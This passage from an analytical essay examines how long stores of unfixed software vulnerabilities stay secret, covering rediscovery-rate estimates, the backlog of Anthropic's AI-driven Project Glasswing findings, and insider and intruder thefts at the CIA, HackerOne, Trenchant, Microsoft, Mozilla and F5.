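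- **The flaws were different.** RAND studied flaws that had made usable exploits. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular products whose code many people inspect, often for a reward, and a bug that one of them can find is more likely to be within reach of another.
- **The tests for rediscovery were different.** RAND's method needed a flaw to become public. A second report to a vendor was enough for Herr and colleagues, even if it arrived while the bug was still private.
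- **The periods were different.** A stockpiled flaw can stay open for many years. A reported one is usually open to rediscovery only until the vendor fixes it.

Neither study could count an outsider who found a flaw and kept quiet, which is the case that should worry an intelligence agency most. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, counted five Windows flaws in the NSA's stolen files that were still unpatched when the Shadow Brokers' source apparently took them. One was patched in 2014 after attackers were found using it, and Schneier concluded that nobody had independently discovered the other four. One in five over about four years is roughly 5% a year, close to RAND's rate, though five flaws are too few to prove much. But the Buckeye group was using one of those four before the leak. If it copied the attack from the NSA, Schneier's count is right,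 but the flaw still wasn't secret.

### A flaw kept for five years

If the chance that someone else finds a flaw in a given year is r, the chance that nobody has found it after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the chance that somebody has is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At RAND's 5.7%, the chance that somebody has found it within five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. At 15%, the low end of the July 2017 estimate, it is about 56%. Using the revised 12.7% as a yearly rate gives about 49%.

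The same formula gives the risk over shorter periods. The last row uses an invented rate to show the effect of a large increase.

| Yearly rate | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 25% |
| 15% | 1.3% | 3.9% | 15% | 56% |
| 50% (illustrative) | 5.5% | 16% | 50% | 97% |

An agency that keeps 100 flaws secret for five years should expect outsiders to have found about 25 of them at the lower rate and 56 at the 15% rate. Even at a rate it considers low, the agency can be almost certain that some of the flaws are no longer secret.

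The calculation assumes that every flaw has the same chance of rediscovery and that this chance never changes. Both assumptions are doubtful. People tend to find easy flaws first, so those still undiscovered after a few years are probably harder to find than average, and the formula would overstate their later risk. The formula can also understate the risk, because a new search tool or a published attack on similar code can suddenly send many people looking in the same place. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until two teams found it within days of each other.

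In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. For Chrome, that means at least 6.5% of flaws were found again within the first month, more than RAND's figure for a whole year. If secret flaws followed the same pattern, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would prevent fewer collisions than the table suggests, because most would happen in the first 30 days. But quick repairs probably explain some of this pattern, since people have less reason to report a bug once the vendor has fixed it.

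The formula also treats every rediscovery alike. A second finder who reports the flaw to its vendor ends the agency's access but protects the public, while a criminal who finds it does harm. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw should weigh the lost access and the harm separately. CyberScoop quotes Herr as concluding from the higher rates that agencies should keep fewer flaws or review them more strictly. That follows if hostile finders are a reasonable share of all finders, but neither study measured that share.

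### When repairs fall behind

A company that collects flaws to fix them doesn't want any to stay secret for five years. But if flaws arrive faster than engineers can fix them, its records come to resemble an intelligence agency's stockpile, though most entries lack a finished exploit.

The largest public example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers with similar AI models could. Partner organisations search their own products with Mythos Preview, while Anthropic scans open-source projects itself. The open-source part has public counts, which Anthropic last updated on 2 November:

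| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows are not a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. Only 1,862 were sent after outside review, far fewer than the 6,009 candidates that reviewers confirmed. The confirmed total includes duplicates, bugs that were already known and some that maintainers won't fix, so only part of the difference is confirmed bugs still waiting to be reported. Roughly 28,000 candidates had been neither checked by outside reviewers nor reported. Some of those are surely false alarms, but a thief with a capable model could sort through them without waiting for a human reviewer.

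The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% in May to 12% in November, but reports grew too fast for the backlog to shrink. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that presumably counts only bugs that already had a patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws as fixed, with 15 added since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traces the difference to the company's public ledger, where 217 entries have the status "fixed", while the 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws remain open. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but other evidence supports its complaint about the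 burden on maintainers. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

Much less is public about the partners' own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July 2026. Outsiders can't tell how many the partners have fixed. Large companies can assign paid engineers to the work, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. But records of that size would be an obvious target at any partner that has fallen behind.

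After Anthropic reports a flaw, its ledger shows the status and severity ratings but omits the project and the type of bug until the disclosure window closes. Once a patch is out, the company generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that owners have time to install it. The wait will drop to 30 days for flaws reported from January 2027. For its partners' findings, Anthropic has given mainly totals and a few examples, and has promised more detail when patches are widely installed.

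These limits keep the public record from becoming a guide for attackers, but they don't make the private copy any safer. Only repairing or publishing the flaws shortens the time that copy is dangerous. According to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new deadlines, Anthropic has given maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws already past the old 90-day limit, and from 1 January 2027 will publish those still unfixed. Publication makes the records less worth stealing, but it also gives everyone the same information while users have no patch. Whether publishing is worse than keeping the flaws secret depends on how likely a theft is and how many maintainers finish the repairs when they face a firm date.

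### Whether AI has overtaken the old estimates

Both rediscovery studies cover a period when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person or a specialised testing tool. Organisations that handle flaws are now acting as though the old rediscovery rates no longer hold. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines. According to IT之家, the reasoning is that the old 90-day limit assumed that flaws would stay private and that two researchers would rarely find the same one. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that Google's team will move to a 60-day deadline in February 2027 and a 30-day deadline in January 2028.

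These decisions show what well-informed people expect, but neither they nor most of the statistics measure rediscovery. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. More discovery doesn't necessarily mean more collisions, because if software contains a vast number of flaws, two searchers could each find thousands and still share very few.

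The ledger's numbers don't show how often outsiders rediscover the flaws. VulnCheck believes that the rise in entries marked as duplicates, from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, is direct evidence that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings. A bug that an outsider had already reported would more likely be among the 419 withdrawn entries, which also include retractions and entries that Anthropic had merely edited.

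Duplicates make up about 22% of the ledger's 7,349 entries, so the company's models often found the same bug more than once. Some duplicates may be one fault showing up in several places, and repeated scans by one company are far from independent. But if similar models tend to find the same flaws, another organisation running a comparable model on the same public code should find many of them too. Two human researchers with different habits would probably find fewer of the same flaws.

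Benchmarks support the same suspicion. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. People or older tools had already found these flaws, so a model that scores well is rediscovering them. The test is easier than searching real software, however, because there is always a flaw to find.

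So far there is little sign that attackers are independently using the flaws Anthropic finds. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to the company and knew of attacks on only two. This is mildly reassuring, but those flaws are already public, and rediscovery would do the most harm among the thousands still waiting for a patch. An attacker who uses a secret flaw carefully may also escape notice.

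On this evidence, the old rates are no longer safe estimates for flaws in public code that current models can search, though they may still be a reasonable floor. The change is probably smaller for systems whose code outsiders can't obtain, but no 2026 study has repeated the RAND or Herr work to test this. If the yearly rate had reached 50%, as in the table's last row, a 90-day embargo would carry a 16% chance of rediscovery and a 30-day one about 5.5%. Anthropic's new deadline would make good sense at a yearly rate of 50%, but much less at 5.7%.

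It may also be wrong now to assume that others find secret flaws at a steady yearly rate. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had in an earlier version with an older model. A flaw could therefore stay secret for years and then become easy for many people to find in the week a stronger model is released. The US board's yearly review is badly suited to that. It would be better for agencies to reconsider their secret flaws whenever a much stronger model comes out, and for anyone keeping a store of AI findings to reconsider its holding times then too.

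## Guarding against insiders: Vault 7

More than a year after the Shadow Brokers' first posting, investigators still did not know whether an insider had taken the NSA's tools. The CIA's loss of its hacking tools is easier to study because a jury convicted one of the agency's programmers of the theft and an internal inquiry recorded the weaknesses that had made it possible.

### The theft and the trials

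Joshua Schulte wrote software from 2012 to 2016 at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which carries out the agency's hacking operations. For a time he also administered one of the centre's servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* gives the prosecutors' account of what he did.

In March 2016, after disputes between Schulte and another developer, the centre moved him to a different branch. In April he used his administrator rights to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. The centre noticed, warned him and ordered administrator rights transferred from the developers to another division. But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one server before losing his rights, and the session still worked. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his rights,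 break into the backups and copy the centre's tool archives. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks from his home computer and wiped the computer's drives on 5 May.

WikiLeaks began publishing on 7 March 2017, 321 days after the theft. VICE reported that the first release held 8,761 documents and files by WikiLeaks' own count. WikiLeaks had published another 25 releases by November. By mid-October it had described 35 tools, but it had published mainly user and training guides and only a little source code. The guides revealed a lot about how the CIA worked, but readers would still have had to build most of the tools, whereas the Shadow Brokers had released finished exploits.

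The case against Schulte ended almost seven years after the first release. In March 2020 a jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but, according to The Hacker News' *CIA Hacker*, could not agree on eight counts concerning the theft and the leak. He acted as his own lawyer at the retrial and, according to The Dissenter's *Jury Finds Former CIA Programmer Guilty Of Leaking CIA Hacking Materials*, again denied being the source. The second jury convicted him on nine counts in July 2022. A judge later threw out one of them, an obstruction count, as myMotherLode's *Former CIA employee's conviction confirmed after largest theft of top-secret information* reports. In September 2023 he was convicted at another trial over child sexual abuse images the FBI had found on his computer.

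On 1 February 2024, Judge Jesse Furman sentenced Joshua Schulte to 40 years in prison, most of it for the leak. This was the longest sentence so far for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying, according to *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, a newsletter from the press-freedom group RCFP. Prosecutors said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, but gave no public breakdown. Furman told the court, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage" (Fortune, 2024).

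Schulte's arrest did not stop the leaks either, because an insider who loses access can still disclose what they remember. In jail, Schulte used smuggled phones to email a reporter classified details of the centre's network and staffing.

### What the inquiry found

The CIA set up a WikiLeaks Task Force, which reported to the agency's director on 17 October 2017. The Justice Department later filed an excerpt in court. In June 2020 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, released the redacted text with a letter asking why intelligence agencies' security was still poor. Wyden (2020) is the main public record of the inquiry. The Task Force called day-to-day security at the centre "woefully lax" and listed failures on DevLAN, the network where developers wrote and stored the tools.

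DevLAN's users shared administrator-level passwords. Schneier on Security's *CIA Dirty Laundry Aired* describes trial evidence that the passwords were also weak and that the team had posted them on its intranet. Team members joked in chat messages about how the agency's security staff would react, and excused the practice by saying that only their own unit could see the page. Anyone who knows a shared administrator password keeps an administrator's powers even after a manager removes that person's own rights. The logs also can't identify which person used the account. A security officer could have found the problem by searching the intranet, or by asking how many people could log in to each administrator account. But according to prosecutors, Schulte got back in through the open session, so better passwords alone would not have stopped him.

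The centre had also failed to separate most of its sensitive tools, so a developer working on one could reach many others. Old material stayed available to users indefinitely. One person's access was therefore enough to expose years of other people's work. The centre could have seen this in advance just by comparing who could open each tool with who was working on it.

The "Gold folder", which held the final versions of all the tools, had better protection than the rest of DevLAN. The Task Force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, and WikiLeaks had published older versions from another part of the network even though the Gold versions were easier to use. The same thief on the same network therefore probably took the poorly protected files but not the well protected ones, which is the closest the case comes to testing whether protection worked. But the Gold folder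 was also several terabytes, which made it harder to carry away, so protection may not be the whole explanation. Prosecutors later wrote that Schulte had stolen the "entire" development archives. They may have meant only the parts that WikiLeaks drew on, or they may have known more than the Task Force did in 2017.

The Task Force found no effective controls on removable media, such as portable drives. Its lowest estimate of the loss, 180 gigabytes, equals 11.6 million pages of text, which is far too much to print but fits on a pocket-sized drive. The centre could have tested its controls by plugging an unregistered drive into DevLAN and seeing whether anyone asked about it. A complete ban might not have been practical. Some of the centre's tools were for operations in which someone with access to the target's network helped to install or run them, so staff presumably had to carry some software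 out of the building. A register of approved drives, with a record of what staff copied to each, would have interfered less with that work.

DevLAN also lacked a thorough audit record on its servers and user activity monitoring, which is software that records what each person does and flags unusual behaviour. The CIA already had these safeguards on its main office network. The centre did catch Schulte changing his own permissions, but the copying of a whole archive raised no alarm. The Task Force thought monitoring "could have deterred, detected, and possibly prevented the theft". A drill in which a trusted employee copied a large dummy archive one evening would have exposed the gap by showing how long it took anyone to notice. However, an administrator who can delete log files can defeat logging unless the system also sends copies to a machine the administrator does not control.

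Finally, the centre had built tools without preparing "mitigation packages" in case the tools became public. The published text does not define the term, but for an exploit, a useful package would probably include a description of the flaw ready to send to the vendor, a way for defenders to recognise the tool, and a list of operations to stop or change. Without packages, staff had to start this work after WikiLeaks had begun to publish. The NSA's experience shows the value of preparation, since Microsoft patched the EternalBlue flaw a month before the exploit became public. Missing packages are easy to detect by picking a tool at random and asking to see its package. Unlike the other safeguards, a package is useful whether the tool gets out through an employee, an outside intruder or an accident.

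DevLAN had these weaknesses even though it was certified and accredited and met every CIA requirement in force at the time. The tests described above would have been more informative than an audit against those requirements because they show what a thief could do.

The Task Force also faulted how the agency handled warning signs about people. The medical office, human resources, security staff, counterintelligence officers and line managers did not always share what they knew. The agency's security reviews and training for people with special access concentrated on the main office network and left out people with similar powers on systems like DevLAN. In Schulte's case, a dispute, an unwelcome transfer and an abuse of administrator rights all occurred within about two months. None of these proves that someone is about to steal secrets, and an agency could not function for long if it treated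 every workplace quarrel as a sign of espionage. But an employee who has just restored powers that managers had taken away is a good candidate for closer monitoring, at least for a few weeks.

### A loss that nobody could measure

The Task Force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Investigators could not narrow the range because DevLAN had no reliable record of what its users copied. They had to make what they called educated assumptions about the size and timing of the theft, based partly on what WikiLeaks had published by then.

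For every tool that might have been in the stolen archive but had not appeared on WikiLeaks, the CIA had to either give up a working tool or keep using one that an enemy might recognise. With a record of which files the thief had copied, it would have faced this choice only for tools it knew had been stolen.

The range concerns a theft that the CIA learned of only when WikiLeaks announced it. If a state had taken the same files and kept quiet, the Task Force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and the same was true of most of the data on the agency's other operational systems. WikiLeaks wanted readers, so it had reason to announce what it had. A foreign intelligence service has reason to keep a theft secret, because an agency that discovers one will change its tools and look for the thief.

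A store's owner therefore learns very little from a year with no known leaks unless the store is well monitored. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that someone secretly copied the store last year. If its monitoring catches 80% of such thefts and has raised no alarm, the chance falls to about 2%, which is 0.1 × 0.2 divided by (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9). If the store has no monitoring, the chance is still 10%. These rates are invented, but the reasoning applies to any organisation that cites the absence of known leaks as evidence that its records are safe.

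### Culture or one determined insider

The Task Force blamed a culture that had developed over years and too often favoured "creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". Under pressure to meet growing operational needs, the centre had concentrated on building hacking tools and neglected the security of its own network. Across the CIA, units had for years run their own systems outside the control of the main IT department because they wanted speed and particular functions. The systems' owners could largely decide how, or whether, to police themselves, and no single officer had the authority to make every system secure.

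The CIA had real reasons to work this way. Programmers write better tools when they can read and reuse each other's code. Restricting access slows them down every day, and the benefit appears only if someone turns out to be a thief. But the Task Force admitted that the agency had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew were necessary after earlier breaches elsewhere in the US government.

An agency has some reason to favour a cultural explanation, because it spreads the blame widely. The Task Force said it would be unfair to blame the centre's current managers, most of whom had arrived after the theft. Wyden's letter gives the cultural explanation some outside support. It cites an inspector general's finding that 20 earlier security recommendations to the intelligence agencies remained open, and press reports that their top-secret network still lacked multi-factor authentication, which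 requires a second proof of identity besides a password. These lapses concern the agencies in general, so they are weak evidence about the hacking centre itself, but they do suggest that a frank report is not enough to change habits.

Prosecutors focused on Schulte himself, saying that he wanted revenge for the CIA's response to his security breaches and that he prepared a way back in before losing his administrator rights. On this view, a determined insider with administrator powers will defeat most controls, whatever the organization's security culture. Administrators need to change permissions, read backups and manage logs to do their jobs, and a thief can use each of these powers.

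This is a good argument against relying on access rules alone. Stricter limits on who may open each tool would do little to stop someone who can rewrite the limits or copy the backups. But by 20 April Schulte was no longer supposed to be an administrator, and he succeeded because the centre had not fully revoked his powers. Closing every open session when the centre revoked his rights would have blocked the route that prosecutors described. Logs stored elsewhere would have survived his deletions, and a working alarm could have alerted the agency that night instead of the following March.

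The motives and skill of one insider probably explain why a theft happened in that office in that month, but not why the thief could take so much or why nobody noticed for almost a year. The Task Force's account is more convincing on those two points. Many other developers worked under the same lax rules and none is known to have stolen the archives, but the lack of monitoring makes this weak evidence that none did.

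### HackerOne: a thief with ordinary access

HackerOne runs programmes in which companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, so its database holds unfixed bugs in many firms' products. In 2022 an employee claimed rewards for flaws that other people had reported. The employee had access from 4 April to 23 June, nearly all of their two and a half months at the company, and used it to approach seven customers outside the platform.

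On 22 June a customer complained about an anonymous report that matched one it had already received through HackerOne. According to The Daily Swig's *HackerOne employee stole data from bug bounty reports for financial gain*, the customer gave detailed reasons for doubting that this was a genuine rediscovery, and the sender had reportedly used intimidating language. The case complicates the rediscovery figures in the studies of software flaws, because what looks like an independent find may mean that someone has been reading the store.

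The Stack reported that HackerOne's staff identified a suspect within 11 hours of receiving the customer's detailed concerns and cut off the employee's access within a day. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*, the company credited its earlier spending on logging for the speed of the investigation. HackerOne could check everything the employee had opened and notify the customers involved. The CIA's Task Force had far more time but could not establish how much data Schulte had copied, even to within a factor of 100.

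Logging neither prevented nor revealed the misuse, because the employee's access looked normal. When critics complained that too many staff could read the database, HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice replied that this access was central to the person's daily work. Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* lists the company's planned changes, including better logging, staff dedicated to insider threats, stricter screening of new employees and more separation of data. A Twitter account with the handle that HackerOne attributed to the employee accused the company of making "baseless claims". The Stack could not establish what lay behind the account's complaints.

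The public was fairly lucky that the thief, an employee, wanted money from the companies whose products had the flaws, and so told the people who could fix them. A broker that sells exploits to governments might have paid much more.

### Trenchant: a thief in charge

Peter Williams sold exploits to a broker. He worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and selected allies, and had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), based on court documents, reports that he used a false name to contact a Russian company in April 2022 and agreed to sell it a first tool for about $240,000. Over three years he sold it at least eight exploits or parts of exploits.

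Trenchant protected its sensitive code from outsiders by keeping it on a network with no internet connection, the sort of safeguard the CIA's critics might have recommended. Williams had legitimate access and copied the code to a portable hard drive in the company's Washington and Sydney offices. He then moved it to a personal computer, removed details that pointed to him or the company, and sent it to the buyer.

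In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager the same month. The company opened an internal inquiry and had him oversee the investigator. The only breach of the secure network it found was that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. In February 2025 Trenchant suspended another employee and later dismissed him. He learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing exploits, which he denies. In June 2025 Williams agreed to another sale, for $500,000, days before he met the FBI to discuss the thefts. He confessed that August, when agents showed him their evidence.

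He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026 to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He was to receive more than $4 million under the contracts and is known to have received about $1.3 million. Prosecutors said he earned over $2.25 million from his job during the same period, so high pay alone is not much of a safeguard.

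The department puts Trenchant's loss at $35 million. Zero Day traces that figure to Williams's own estimate of what just two of the tools were worth. The court ordered him to pay $11.3 million in total. Neither figure measures the harm to people whose devices might be hacked with the tools.

The three cases differ in how the thief got access and what the thief wanted, but in each of them the owner learned of the problem from somebody else:

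| | CIA | HackerOne | Trenchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's position | Developer who had lost administrator rights | New employee with normal access | Senior manager |
| Time from the start of the misuse to the alarm | 321 days | At most 79 days | About 30 months |
| Who raised the alarm | WikiLeaks, by publishing | A customer | The FBI |
| What the thief did with the material | Gave it to a publisher | Reported the flaws again for money | Sold it to a broker |

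Three cases cannot show how common insider theft is, and they are skewed towards thefts that outsiders noticed. If the buyer had used Williams's tools more discreetly, the company might never have found out. Still, the cases show that an owner needs a way for customers, vendors and police to report suspicious matches, and needs to take those reports seriously. They also show why the person running an inquiry should have had no access to the missing material. Trenchant put a senior employee who seemed trustworthy in charge of its inquiry, and the thefts went on for months.

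### Where Williams's tools went

Williams knew that the tools were spreading when he sold at least one more. He told the FBI that a South Korean broker was using code he recognised as his own, which he had sold to the Russian company. In February 2026 the US Treasury named the buyer as Operation Zero and sanctioned it. In a statement quoted by Hansen, a reporter at the news site MeriTalk, the Treasury said the company had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury did not identify that user, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

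Williams's lawyer argued that he had chosen the products "least likely to create harm" and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that they would reach the Russian government. Prosecutors replied, in effect, that the tools could have given access to millions of computers and devices. Williams had also learned from the South Korean episode that he could not control where the tools went.

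A separate discovery suggests how widely such tools can spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that at least three parties used in 2025. In February, a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China put it on many fake financial sites, where it stole cryptocurrency and financial information. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that researchers think the kit may have originated in the United States.

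Google does not know how the kit spread but suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits. Its account does not mention Williams or Trenchant, so the kit is not evidence of what happened to his tools. It does show that exploits sold or used in secret can reach ordinary criminals within a year, even if nobody publishes them. By then Apple had fixed the flaws, and the kit did not work against the latest version of the iPhone's software, so the people still at risk, as with WannaCry, were those who had not updated.

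## Guarding against intruders and finding out what they took

Schulte, Williams and the HackerOne employee all began with legitimate access to the records they misused. Outsiders have to break in first, which gives a store's owner one more chance to stop them. But if they succeed, the owner may know much less about them than about an insider. Even after finding traces of the intruders on its network, the owner may never learn who they were, which records they read or what they did with the records.

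Outsiders are known to have broken into at least four organisations that keep records of unfixed flaws: the software makers Microsoft and Mozilla, the networking equipment maker F5, and a Dutch non-profit that passes reports of flaws to vendors. The organisations differed widely in how much they told the public about what the intruders took.

### The break-in at Microsoft

In early 2013 a skilled group of hackers broke into computers at Apple, Facebook, Twitter and other large technology companies. At Microsoft, the group reached the internal database the company used to track bugs in its software. The database described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other widely used products.

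The public learned of this only in October 2017, from Reuters. Interaksyon's *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack* (2017), a reprint of the Reuters report, draws on five former employees, whom Reuters interviewed separately. Microsoft declined to discuss the incident, so the details rest on those employees' memories. The break-in itself is hard to doubt, because two current employees told Reuters that Microsoft stood by its study of whether anyone had used the stolen information, and the company would not have needed such a study if nobody had reached the database.

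Security researchers know the group as Morpho, Butterfly or Wild Neutron. In 2017 it was still active, and experts disagreed about whether a government backed it. This made the theft harder to assess, because a spy agency would probably have used the flaws against a few chosen targets, while criminals might have sold them or used them widely.

The group got into the companies through employees' Apple computers, then moved into the internal networks. According to the former employees, little more than a password protected Microsoft's bug database at the time. After the breach, Microsoft separated the database from the rest of the corporate network and began requiring two proofs of identity.

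Both changes addressed what had gone wrong. An intruder on an ordinary employee's computer could no longer reach the database directly, and a stolen password was no longer enough to open it. Neither fully protects against an intruder who takes over the computer of an engineer with access to the database, because the engineer has already passed the checks. Limiting how many records one person can open in a day would help, as would an alarm when someone exceeds the limit. The changes also did not help establish what the earlier thief had read, which Microsoft's staff now had to work out.

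By then the company had made its only public statement. On 22 February 2013, more than a week after the first news stories about the wider attacks, it confirmed "a similar security intrusion" to those at Facebook and Apple. It said that a small number of computers had been infected, including some in its Mac business unit, and that it had no evidence that customer data had been affected. It did not mention the bug database. The statement may have been accurate, since descriptions of flaws in Windows are not customer data, but it gave customers no reason to think that the intruders had learned how to break into Windows.

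### Looking for the stolen flaws in later attacks

Microsoft staff worried that the thieves were using the flaws to attack other organisations. To find out, the company examined break-ins elsewhere and compared their timing with when each flaw had entered the database and when Microsoft had patched it.

The dates can rule the theft out as the source of an attack, but they can't establish that it was the source:

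| When attackers used the flaw | What investigators can conclude |
|---|---|
| Before the intruders could have read the entry | These attackers had another source |
| After the theft and before the patch | The theft is a possible source, but so are rediscovery and a purchase from someone else |
| After the patch | The attackers could have learned of the flaw from the patch itself |

Even the first row shows only where the earliest attackers got their information. The thieves could still have read the same entry later and started their own attacks.

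Reuters gives two accounts of what Microsoft found. In the first, the company found no evidence that anyone had used the stolen information in the break-ins it examined. In the second, the former employees said that attackers had used bugs from the database in later attacks but could have learned of them elsewhere. Both accounts can be true if "no evidence" meant only that nothing pointed specifically to the theft as the attackers' source. The second would worry customers much more, because it means that attackers knew about some of the flaws in the stolen records.

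Three of the five former employees thought Microsoft had too little data for a firm conclusion. One said the investigators had definitely found that the thieves took bugs, but had not checked very thoroughly whether anyone was using them.

Part of the trouble was that the company relied on reports that computers send automatically when software crashes to detect attacks. Some security experts told Reuters that most sophisticated attacks don't cause a crash, and that the most heavily targeted machines, such as those holding sensitive government information, are the least likely to send such reports. The method therefore worked worst on the kind of attack that a group this skilled would probably make.

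Suppose thieves take records of 200 unfixed flaws, and other attackers would normally exploit 1% of such flaws before a patch arrives. Investigators should then expect about two of the 200 to appear in attacks even if the thieves use none. If the thieves use three more, the total rises to five. Without the thieves, five or more would appear only about 5% of the time, so investigators who could see every attack would have good reason to suspect them.

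Now suppose the investigators notice only one in five exploited flaws. They would expect to see 0.4 exploited flaws if the thieves are idle and one if the thieves are active. A single sighting would then mean little, because they would see at least one about a third of the time even with idle thieves. Seeing none would not rule out active thieves either, since that would also happen about a third of the time when thieves are active. Microsoft's numbers are not public, but any investigator with poor visibility faces the same difficulty.

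The comparison would be more useful with a log of the entries that the intruders opened, because investigators could ignore the rest. They could also compare the stolen flaws with similar ones added to the database after the intruders had lost access. If attackers exploited the stolen flaws far more often, rediscovery would be unlikely to explain the difference. An owner can also plant a few entries in advance that describe nonexistent flaws. Anyone who later tries to use one has almost certainly seen the database or a copy of it. But a careful thief might test entries privately and discard the false ones, so a lack of such attempts would not prove that the real entries were safe.

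These methods all take time, but the owner has to decide at once which flaws to fix first and whom to warn. According to the former employees, the finding that attackers could have had other sources helped justify Microsoft's decision not to disclose the breach. That gave an inconclusive result too much weight, because the study could not show that customers had been safe, though it might have supported a claim that no harm had yet come to light.

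### Mozilla counts its losses

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had a similar breach and published far more about it. In September 2015 it reported that an intruder had used a privileged user's password to read restricted entries in its bug tracker. The user had used the same password on another website, which had also been breached. The intruder had access from at least September 2014, and possibly a year earlier.

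Mozilla could tell that the intruder had opened 185 non-public entries, 53 of which described severe flaws. It had already released fixes for 43 of those flaws by the time the intruder read the entries, which left ten that the intruder could use against fully updated browsers. The total of 185 therefore exaggerates the danger, since only about one in 18 entries gave the intruder a severe, unfixed flaw.

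Those ten flaws also differed in how dangerous they were. Two stayed open for less than a week after the intruder could have read about them, five for between a week and 36 days, and the other three for 131, 157 and 335 days. These three account for at least three quarters of the total time the ten flaws were open to the intruder. Fixing a handful of old bugs faster would have reduced the exposure more than cutting a few days from every repair.

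Someone used one of the ten flaws in an attack that collected private files from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Mozilla believed that the information had come from its tracker. That is plausible, but a single match doesn't rule out that the attacker learned of the flaw from someone who found it independently. Herr and colleagues found a 14% rediscovery rate for Firefox, so it would not be surprising if someone else had found one of the ten. However, most people who rediscover a bug report it, and it would be a much more suspicious coincidence for a hostile person to find one while an intruder was reading the tracker.

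Mozilla had no sign that anyone had exploited the other nine. Like Microsoft's finding, this depends on how many attacks the organisation could see. But Mozilla's users at least knew how many flaws there were and how long each had gone unfixed, so they could judge the remaining risk.

### F5 and the theft of source code

F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of products that manage and protect traffic to large organisations' websites and applications. In a regulatory filing of 15 October 2025, F5 disclosed that a state-backed group had gained long-term access to some of its systems, including the one in which it developed BIG-IP. F5 had discovered the intrusion on 9 August. The intruders had taken files containing part of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was working to fix.

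F5 did not believe the stolen information covered any critical flaws, or any that would let an attacker run code on a device remotely. It knew of no one exploiting its undisclosed flaws. On the day of the announcement, it released patches for more than 40 flaws but did not say how many of them the thieves had read about. The same day, CISA ordered US federal agencies to find their F5 products and install the updates.

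The patches made the stolen bug records useless against any device whose owner installed them. They did much less about the stolen source code, which the thieves could keep searching for flaws that F5 had not found. A capable AI model makes that search easier. A company that loses both kinds of file therefore can't assume it is safe once it has fixed every flaw on its own list. Keeping the bug tracker and the source code on separate systems, with separate passwords and administrators, would make it harder for one intruder to take both.

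F5's reassurance about exploitation has the same limits as Microsoft's comparison. A state-backed group that had stayed hidden inside F5's network for a long time would probably also try to hide its attacks on F5's customers.

### Silence or disclosure

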